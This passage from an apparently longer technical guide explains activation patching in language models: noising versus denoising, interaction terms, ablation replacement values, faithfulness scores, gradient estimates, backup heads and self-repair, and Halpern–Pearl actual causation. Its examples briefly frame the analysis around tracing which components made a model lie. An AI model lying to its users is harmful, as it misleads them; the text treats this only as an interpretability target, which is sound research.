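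The top row is the closest to ordinary patching, and its result is reassuring. When Liu and Chen replaced the residual stream with its value from another prompt, they found no sign that successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. But replacing a single head or neuron is different from replacing the residual stream at one position, because it mixes values from two runs at the same position.

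The figure of about 30 per cent comes from an unusual setting, in which restricted DAS had to find an effective direction without using the most obvious ones and succeeded on only 6 per cent of the verb examples on average. All the suspicious cases came from the last word of the prompt, at layer 20. The result is a reason to distrust directions found this way in Qwen, but not evidence that 30 per cent of ordinary patches use the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism and later components may react to the clamping in ways that distort the measurement.

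The test behind the low figures can miss hidden pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught between 80 and 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes that involved neurons outside their ranges, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that involved only unusual combinations. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, and in the two largest models only about half of the later MLP layers. It can't detect hidden pathways that run through attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that most of the effects it found in unmodified models run through attention.

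### Keeping patches close to natural states

Several methods try to prevent unnatural activations instead of detecting them afterwards. For each patch in DAS training, Grant and colleagues average natural activations that have the intended combination of features, and penalise the patched activation for being far from that average. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

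Grant and colleagues also tested a version of the penalty on artificial data with ten classes. It reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it found worked better on classes left out of training. They acknowledge that the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious departures from natural activations. Liu and Chen's results on distance are another reason for caution, because a patch can be close to natural activations and still trigger a hidden pathway.

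Liu and Chen penalise unnatural activity in later layers instead, though they tested this only on GPT-2. On its gender task, with planted pathways that push neurons out of range, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5 per cent to less than 5 per cent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. With restricted DAS, however, at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways. The penalty made DAS more likely to use the natural route when it was available, but didn't prevent false successes otherwise.

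Other approaches change where the inserted values come from. Liu and Chen mention causal scrubbing, which takes replacement activations from other natural inputs. They also mention work by Luo and colleagues, who train a model of natural activations and use it to bring altered activations closer to natural ones. The choice between zeros, averages and values from other prompts also affects how unusual the patched state is.

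None of these methods could separate h from b in the network at the start of this section, because every patch that separates them is unnatural. A researcher can still compare which later ReLU units are active in patched and natural runs, as Grant and colleagues suggest. With the extra term, this comparison would reveal a unit that is 1 in the patched run and 0 on every natural input. In the original network, the patch activates no new units and turns off ReLU(h − 1), which is also off for natural inputs up to 0.5.

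## Why patching variants disagree about the same component

Two researchers can patch the same component in the same model on the same task, and one can find that it has no effect while the other finds that it accounts for the whole behaviour. This can happen even if neither patch activates a hidden pathway. Both results can be right, because a patching effect is a difference between two states of the network, and the researchers may have compared different pairs.

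### Either head or both heads

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, determine a logit difference that is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In one version of the network, the logit difference is 4 if at least one head has its clean value, and in the other it is 4 only if both do.

Noising A puts its corrupted value into the clean run, so B stays clean, whereas denoising A puts its clean value into the corrupted run, so B stays corrupted.

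| Network | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| The output requires both heads | 4 − 0 = 4 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda call these an OR gate and an AND gate. Patching one head at a time using only noising misses both heads in the OR network, while using only denoising misses both in the AND network. In their terms, noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour.

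"Sufficient" is easy to misread, as they show with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer. The neuron still depends on the head, but its stored activation already reflects what the head copied.

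### The interaction between a component and the rest of the network

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the gap between noising and denoising a formula. It uses the outputs of four runs:

interaction = clean run − corrupted run with the clean activation − clean run with the corrupted activation + corrupted run

Rearranging the terms gives

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

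If either head alone is enough, the interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4, and the noising effect is 4 − 4 = 0. If the output requires both heads, the interaction is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4, and the noising effect is 0 + 4 = 4. The equation holds exactly for every pair of prompts because it is only arithmetic on four outputs. A positive interaction means that the component has a larger effect when the rest of the network is in its clean state.

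Researchers use the term "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for different quantities. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for the noising effect and call the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect" (PIE). Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for what they call the PIE. In his drug example, a patient goes without the drug but takes the aspirin that the drug would have led to, which corresponds to denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note this difference in a footnote and follow a later convention. Anyone comparing NIEs from two papers therefore has to check, in each paper, which prompt the model ran on and which prompt supplied the activation.

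Denoising and noising each measure a component's effect with the rest of the network in a particular state. The word "pure" suggests that only denoising measures the real effect, but the equation can also be rearranged to give the denoising effect as the noising effect minus the interaction. If the output requires both heads, A's denoising effect is 0, yet the output would fall from 4 to 0 without A's clean value.

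### Why the gap depends on the prompts

Let h be what a head adds to the residual stream, b everything else in the stream at that point, and z = h + b. Later layers compute the output from z. If that computation is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), a given change to h changes the output by the same amount whatever b is, so the interaction is zero. If it isn't affine, the effect of changing h depends on b.

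Suppose the output is z + z², and that h and b are both 0 in the corrupted run and both d in the clean run.

| d | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

When d is ten times smaller, the interaction is a hundred times smaller, but the denoising effect is only about eighteen times smaller. Noising and denoising therefore nearly agree when the clean and corrupted activations are close. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version for smooth networks:

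interaction = δₕᵀ H δ_b

Here δₕ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ_b is the change in the rest of the stream, and H is a matrix of second derivatives (which measure curvature) averaged over the region between the four runs. In the example, their product is d × 2 × d = 2d². In an experiment that moved the patched activation of six heads in GPT-2 small gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

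The interaction can also be zero in a nonlinear network if the effects of h and b add up, as they do in the small network used earlier, y = ReLU(h − 1) + b. With input 1 as the clean run and input 0 as the corrupted one, noising and denoising h both give an effect of 1. With the hidden pathway added, denoising still gives 1, but noising gives −1 because the patch raises the output from 2 to 3. A hidden pathway can therefore make the two methods disagree, though most disagreements can be explained without one.

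Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by its average noising effect and again by its average denoising effect to see how much the choice between the two matters. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | one word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
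| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | the names swap roles | 0.919 |
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 medium | three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Later years | GPT-2 small | two digits of a year | 0.513 |
| Later years | GPT-2 XL | two digits of a year | 0.10 |

The most informative comparison is between the two results for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, because only the corrupted prompts differ. In the task on later years, the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the corrupted prompt changes 32 to 01. This changes the text only slightly, but the rankings differ a lot, so researchers can't judge from the wording alone whether two prompts are close enough.

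In 2020, Vig and colleagues reported that the two directions of patching nearly agreed for attention heads, and assumed that there was no interaction. But their prompts differed by only one pronoun. Some benchmarks have a similar limitation. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because they know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such models, so a method can do well on most of them without having to handle interactions.

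### Which heads each ranking misses

The largest disagreements in GPT-2 small are easy to interpret because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table shows each head's effects on the logit difference, with its rank among all 144 heads in brackets. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

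| Head | Class | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1st) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12th) |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142nd) |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1st) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2nd) |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63rd) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5th) |

Head L9H9 copies "Mary" to the output. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so inserting the head's clean output makes a large difference. In the clean run, where the rest of the network also favours "Mary", replacing the head's output lowers the score of "Mary" by only 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294. For L9H6, the two variants disagree even about the sign of the head's effect. Inserting its clean output into the corrupted run raises the score of "Mary", but so does replacing that output in the clean run.

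Ranking by noising understates the importance of the Name Movers and the backup heads that resemble them. Four of those backup heads rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. The circuit has 26 heads, and all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 does by denoising. These heads help later heads find the name to avoid, so restoring their signal in a prompt without "Mary" or "John" can't do much to favour one name over the other.

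Choosing prompts on which the two rankings agree doesn't solve this. If the names only swap roles, the interaction almost disappears, but noising then ranks all four Induction Heads, including L5H5, outside the top 26. The sentence still contains a repeated name after the swap, so patching shows less about how the model detects repetition.

All of these numbers are averages. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the average effect, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect on any single prompt.

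### Which value replaces the activation

Ablation raises a similar problem, because "without the component" doesn't specify what replaces it. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of whichever of two names is right, and the rest of the network adds 1, so the logit difference is 3. The first name is right on half of the prompts and the second on the other half, so the head's average output favours neither.

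Replacing the head's output with zero or its average lowers the logit difference to 1 on every prompt, and the model is always right. Replacing it with the head's output from a random other prompt gives a logit difference of 3 half the time and −1 the other half. The mean logit difference is still 1, but the model is wrong on half of the prompts. On those prompts, the claim "Without this head, the model would have got this one right" is true if the replacement is zero or the average, but false if it is the output from another prompt.

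Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the rest of the network needs. Spoofing adds misleading information, which can make the network treat the prompt as a different one or put it into a state that training never prepared it for. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with one constant for all prompts, and choose the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones:

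a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs a

No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement draws from a set of constants, so its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant in the set.

For the median component on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the loss from this optimal ablation was 11 per cent of the loss from zero ablation, 33 per cent of that from mean ablation and 18 per cent of that from random resampling. Li and Janson attribute all of the extra loss from the other methods to spoofing. That follows if "without the component" means the best the rest of the network could do. But the optimal constant need not be neutral. If "Mary" were the right answer on most test prompts, the best constant for a Name Mover might always favour "Mary", and the head would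 look less important than it is.

Later work didn't settle on optimal ablation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared circuits found with three kinds of replacement value. Circuits found with values from a corrupted prompt did best, while mean and optimal ablation gave similar, weaker results. But the benchmark also uses corrupted prompts to test the finished circuits, which favours circuits found that way. The comparison shows that a circuit does best when researchers find and test it with the same contrast, so it doesn't show that one replacement value is correct.

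### How the corrupted prompt and the measure change the result

Several studies from 2022 and 2023 corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this with replacing the words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Meng and colleagues had used noise and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found that the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but not with replaced words. The largest effect was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

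Zhang and Nanda's results on indirect object identification suggest that noise does more than remove information. On clean prompts, the Name Movers gave 58 per cent of their attention to the right name. With noise on the repeated name, they gave 26 per cent to the right name and 21 per cent to the wrong one. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered the full logit difference when Zhang and Nanda had replaced the repeated name, but only about half of it when they had added noise. Researchers have since largely stopped using noise, and MIB gives each prompt a fixed corrupted version so that they at least make the same comparison.

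The results also depend on which words change. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the Name Movers when they changed the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary".

Patching can miss a component because of the measure used. In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda measured effects by the probability of the right name, which averaged 0.03 in the corrupted run. Patching can't push a probability below zero, so no harmful head could have an effect worse than −0.03. Their threshold for detecting a harmful head was −0.027, so they missed head L11H10, which scored −0.022 and which Wang and colleagues had found to work against the right name. They did detect it when they used logit difference, which has no such floor.

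Logit difference can also mislead because a corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high logit. A patch that merely disrupts the network can lower that logit and appear to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the logits for the right and wrong answers separately to rule this out.

### Faithfulness scores

After finding a circuit, researchers usually test it by ablating everything else and checking how much of the behaviour survives. They call the result faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' version, as a percentage, is

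faithfulness = 100 × logit difference with only the circuit intact / logit difference of the full model

A circuit can score 100 per cent and still be incomplete. Suppose the helpful heads in a model add 6 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 2, for a total of 4. A circuit with helpful heads that add only 4, and no harmful heads, has the same total and scores 100 per cent. A circuit with all the helpful heads and no harmful ones scores 150 per cent.

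Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into measuring a circuit's faithfulness score: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or connections, what value to insert, at which words to insert it, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all six choices the same way. They found that the scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in method.

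One reason patching variants can disagree is that some ablate components and others ablate connections. Ablating a component alters what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection alters what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating components. Each head in the circuit therefore kept all its connections during the test, including those the circuit leaves out, so the score measured a larger circuit than the one they had described.

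Interaction effects also influence faithfulness, because ablating everything outside a circuit amounts to noising many components at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The totals differ this way because whether the other heads help or hurt the task depends on the state of the circuit. Replacing them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been replaced.

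In MIB, Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two scores. One is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The other measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so leaving out harmful components counts as an error. Both combine results for circuits of many sizes. This makes methods easier to compare, but the scores still depend on the benchmark's choice of corrupted prompts.

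### Estimates from gradients

Patching every component separately takes one run per component, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. Attribution patching multiplies the difference between the original and patched-in activations by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components.

Attribution patching's estimate is exact if the output is an affine function of the activation. In the example with output z + z² and d = 1, the gradient is 1 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run, so attribution patching estimates a denoising effect of 1 and a noising effect of 5. The true effects are 2 and 4. The approximation can therefore make noising and denoising appear to disagree more than they do.

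Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in later parts of the network rather than at the patched component. To account for that curvature, their correction adds ½δᵀHδ to the predicted change in output, where δ is the change in the activation. In the example this term is 1, so the corrected predictions are 1 + 1 = 2 for denoising and −5 + 1 = −4 for noising, and both are exact.

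In real models the output curves in more complicated ways, so Zhang and Wang also tried dividing the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one. They measured the error on the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
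| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works well for some models and tasks, does little for factual recall in Gemma, and makes the estimate for Pythia much worse unless researchers use several steps. Errors of this size can change which heads are included in a circuit. Head L4H11 in GPT-2 small ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction raises it only to 12th.

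In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components exactly, find the typical error of the gradient estimates, and adjust the remaining estimates by that amount. On single prompts in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. For average effects on factual questions, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75 to 79 per cent of the error.

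These methods help researchers decide which of thousands of components to examine, but they aren't needed to support a claim about one component on one prompt, since an exact patch takes only one extra run.

Exact effects don't guarantee a good circuit either. In MIB, circuits built from exact patches of individual connections closely matched GPT-2 small's behaviour on indirect objects, with a distance of 0.02. In a small Qwen model the distance was 0.49, compared with 0.01 for the best gradient method and 0.72 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also note that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many.

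Some estimates change from one sample of prompts to another, even when the method stays the same. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which one team found connections that seemed to help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another from the same task. The team left out these connections and made two other changes to how it selected the rest. Its circuits matched or nearly matched the best earlier ones on most tasks, but did much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B.

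### When disagreement counts against a claim

Each patching result concerns a specific combination of prompt, part of the network, replacement activation, and output measure. A conflicting result refutes a claim only if the claim covers the combination that produced that result.

| Claim | Conflicting result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing L9H6's output with its value from the corrupted prompt lowers the average logit difference | Noising gives −0.473 | The claim is false, because this is the contrast it describes |
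| L9H6's clean output raises the average logit difference in the corrupted run | Noising gives −0.473 | The claim stands, because it is about denoising |
| The model prefers "Mary" whatever replaces this head's output | It prefers "John" with a value from one other prompt | The claim is false, because it covers every replacement |
| This head matters for the task | Noising gives 0 and denoising gives 4 | The claim is too vague to test until someone states the contrast |

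If two results for the same contrast differ, at least one contains an error, perhaps from a gradient estimate or too small a sample of prompts. If the contrasts differ, both results can be correct, and the researcher has to decide which contrast the claim was about.

"Without this component the model would not have lied" is a claim about noising, because it starts from the run where the model lied and takes something away. Suppose a researcher copies the component's activation from that run into a run where the model was honest, and the model now lies. This shows that the activation can cause a lie in the second run, but not that the model would have been honest without it in the first, since another component might have been enough, as B is when either head will do. To test the claim, the researcher has to replace the activation in the run that contained the lie and report what replaced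 it. If the lie disappears with an average value but remains with a value from an honest prompt, the claim holds only for replacement with the average.

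## Backup components and what removal shows about necessity

A component may have contributed to a model's lie even if the model still lies after a researcher replaces that component's activation, because another component may have taken over its role. If removing a component changes the output, that is also unreliable evidence that the model needed it.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across this problem in 2022 while checking whether they had missed any Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name to the output. They replaced the outputs of all three known heads with averages, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They searched again for heads that write directly to the output and found others copying the name. They picked the eight with the strongest direct influence after the removal and named them Backup Name Mover Heads.

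In the intact model, four of the eight backup heads behaved much like Name Movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subject of each clause.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the takeover more closely. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise was limiting the drop, they removed the Name Movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. Removing the Name Movers therefore lowers the logit difference by about 0.28 if the backups can respond and 0.85 if they can't.

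Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a fully dormant backup can have the same activation and gradient as an irrelevant component, and removing either one changes nothing. To tell them apart, a researcher has to remove the main components and then see which of the others have become more important. On the indirect object task, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. But in tests on other groups of heads, its scores agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

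MLP layers show the same problem on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP layer after the first and GPT-2 small still did the task well, but it could not do the task when they removed all of them. Someone who tested these layers one at a time would correctly find that no single layer is necessary, but might wrongly infer that the model could do the task with all of them removed.

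### Self-repair in larger models

Researchers use the term self-repair when later components change in a way that offsets part of the effect of removing an earlier one. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues looked for it in Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts. Before and after each replacement, they measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the top token's score, not counting any effect through later layers.

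"The Hydra Effect" reports that when one attention layer's output was replaced, a later attention layer often contributed more. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's score, lowered it less when the output of the attention layer promoting that token was replaced. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

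Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues use two tiny networks to show why a removal that changes nothing is hard to interpret. In both, the output is x + f, where x is a component that copies the input and f is a later component that responds to x. Here is what happens with an input of 5.

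| | Erasure: f cancels x | Self-repair: f replaces x if x is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| x set to 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Removing x doesn't change the output of either network. But x never affects the output of the first network, while it normally supplies the whole output of the second.

### Noisy compensation and two of its sources

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They tested several families of models, using a million tokens for many of them, and focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Their measure is

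self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

When an attention head was removed, many later layers in every model family tested compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair. This compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

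Part of the compensation came from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the network computes the logits. Removing a head whose output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and scales up what remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it shrinks the stream enough to scale up the rest by 2 per cent. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough.

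Another part of the compensation came from neurons that normally offset some of the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but which ones varied between prompts. For one head they studied closely, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

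Neither mechanism requires a component that stays inactive until another fails. Rushing and Nanda suggest, more speculatively, that successive layers refine a prediction of the next token, so if one head doesn't do a task, a later head that can do it will. In support, they note that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed. But they report that some basic types of head, such as induction heads, don't seem to have this kind of backup.

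### Compensation as a standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components always counteract an earlier one. When a researcher removes the earlier component, the later ones have less to counteract, so the output changes less than expected. On this account, self-repair is mostly not a reaction to the removal.

Removing a component can't test this idea, because it compares only two states. A backup that switches on suddenly and an opponent that eases off gradually can look the same before and after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they identified one or two neurons, the core, that carried slightly more than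 half of the verdict. They set these to values on a scale:

activation = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements, Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the original, and λ is the dose. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the original statement and 2 on the other, so m = 4 and Δ = −4.

| Dose λ | Activation | What it corresponds to |
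|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | the normal run |
| 0 | 4 | the neuron favours neither verdict |
| −1 | 2 | a patch from the other statement |
| −2 | 0 | zero ablation, in this example |

Zero ablation here removes the signal and also pushes the neuron's activation beyond its value on the opposite statement. The size of the change would differ on other pairs, so a researcher who sets a component to zero on many prompts is testing many different interventions.

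At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each of 81 later directions, such as the output of a single neuron, contributed to the right verdict. They did this by replacing the direction's activation with the one it would have on the other statement at the mirror-image dose, and recording how far the score for the right verdict fell. They propose that this contribution, E, follows a straight line:

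E = own + γλ

"Own" is a direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. A direction with negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the core, and one with positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it, the fitted line on true statements is roughly E = −0.33 − 0.73λ. The neuron lowers the score for the right verdict by 1.06 in the normal run (λ = 1) and by 0.33 when the core's signal is removed (λ = 0). It still works against the right verdict after the removal, but someone who saw only those two numbers might describe the 0.73 difference as compensation.

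Of the 81 directions, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, all with slopes reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that promote or suppress words about truth, so those proportions may not hold for the rest of the network. They fitted the lines at doses 1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9 per cent of the range of a direction's responses, and the lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model.

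This is good evidence that the average response is gradual. It is weaker evidence for a straight line, because the new doses lie between the old ones, and both a curve and simple interpolation between neighbouring points predicted the responses better than the line did. The line also fails beyond a dose of −1, where the response levels off. Because the measurements are averages, they could look smooth even if a component switched on suddenly at a different dose for each prompt.

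The main experiment covered only true-or-false verdicts, read from a single word. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small by varying the dose on two Name Movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven acted as counterweights. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope. It is a Negative Name Mover, a head that lowers the score of the correct name.

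If Ahmad and colleagues are right, "backup" is a misleading name for many of these components. But their account only explains why a removal has a small effect; it doesn't change the size of that effect. The model still gives the same answer without the Name Movers, whether a later head switches on or stops suppressing that answer.

### Which backups respond?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the Name Movers as a group and checked whether each remaining head's noising effect changed. A positive effect means the head raises the logit difference.

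| Head | Class | Name Movers intact | Name Movers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | Backup Name Mover | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| L11H2 | Backup Name Mover | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.25 | +0.27 |

L10H2 acts as a backup, as its name suggests, and L11H2's effect on the right name changes from negative to positive. The largest change in the table is in L10H7, which isn't a backup head but no longer has a negative effect on the right name.

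Three other supposed backups, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, changed by at most 0.02. They are among the four that Wang and colleagues found most similar to Name Movers. These three heads appear to be ordinary contributors that help by about the same amount whether or not the Name Movers are there. The slopes Ahmad and colleagues measured fit this pattern, since L11H2 and L10H2 have the steepest slopes among the backup heads and L10H1 the flattest.

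Researchers don't always find a backup when they look for one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to process animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, and then searched what remained with the same method. It found almost nothing that could replace them. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections, but the result is still better evidence of necessity than removing the circuits alone.

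### Two ways to hide a cause

Philosophers studied this problem long before activation patching existed. In 1973, David Lewis proposed that an outcome causally depends on an event if the outcome would have occurred with the event and would not have occurred without it. Mueller argues that most causal work in interpretability assumes this kind of theory and therefore misses the same cases.

In the earlier example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have shattered the bottle, this is overdetermination. If Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives, this is preemption. In both cases the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so by Lewis's test the shattering doesn't depend on her throw.

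Lewis accepted that there can be causation without direct dependence, through a chain of dependence. This doesn't cover Suzy's case, because the shattering doesn't depend on her rock hitting the bottle either. If her rock had missed, Billy's would have hit.

Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and says that ablation would find the first component but not its backup. But if the backup restores the whole effect, removing the first component does not change the output, and a researcher misses both.

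Overdetermination may be rarer in practice. It could arise if two neurons each pushed a third close to its maximum, so that removing either one had little effect. When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model. The contributions of components that do similar jobs usually add up, so each component has a measurable effect of its own, as L10H10 and L10H1 seem to.

### Holding the backup still

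Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that handles preemption. In the version from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which Strobel and colleagues apply to neural networks, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing the event while holding them at their actual values would have prevented the outcome.
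3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) gives equations for the preemption case:

Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws

Billy's rock hits = Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit

bottle shatters = Suzy's rock hits or Billy's rock hits

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's can hit it. To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we remove it while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock doesn't hit. The bottle then survives, so her throw counts as a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle unless we also change something that actually happened, so his throw doesn't count as a cause.

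Removing both throws together would not reveal this difference. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) finds four pairs of events in this story whose joint removal would have saved the bottle, but only two actual causes, Suzy's throw and her hit. Similarly, removing a head and its backup together can show that the model needs at least one of them, but not which one produced the output.

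The choice of variables matters too. If the model includes only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy play identical roles. *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl's original paper, points out that such a model can't distinguish preemption from simultaneous hits. A researcher who treats a whole attention layer as one variable has the same difficulty if the layer contains both heads.

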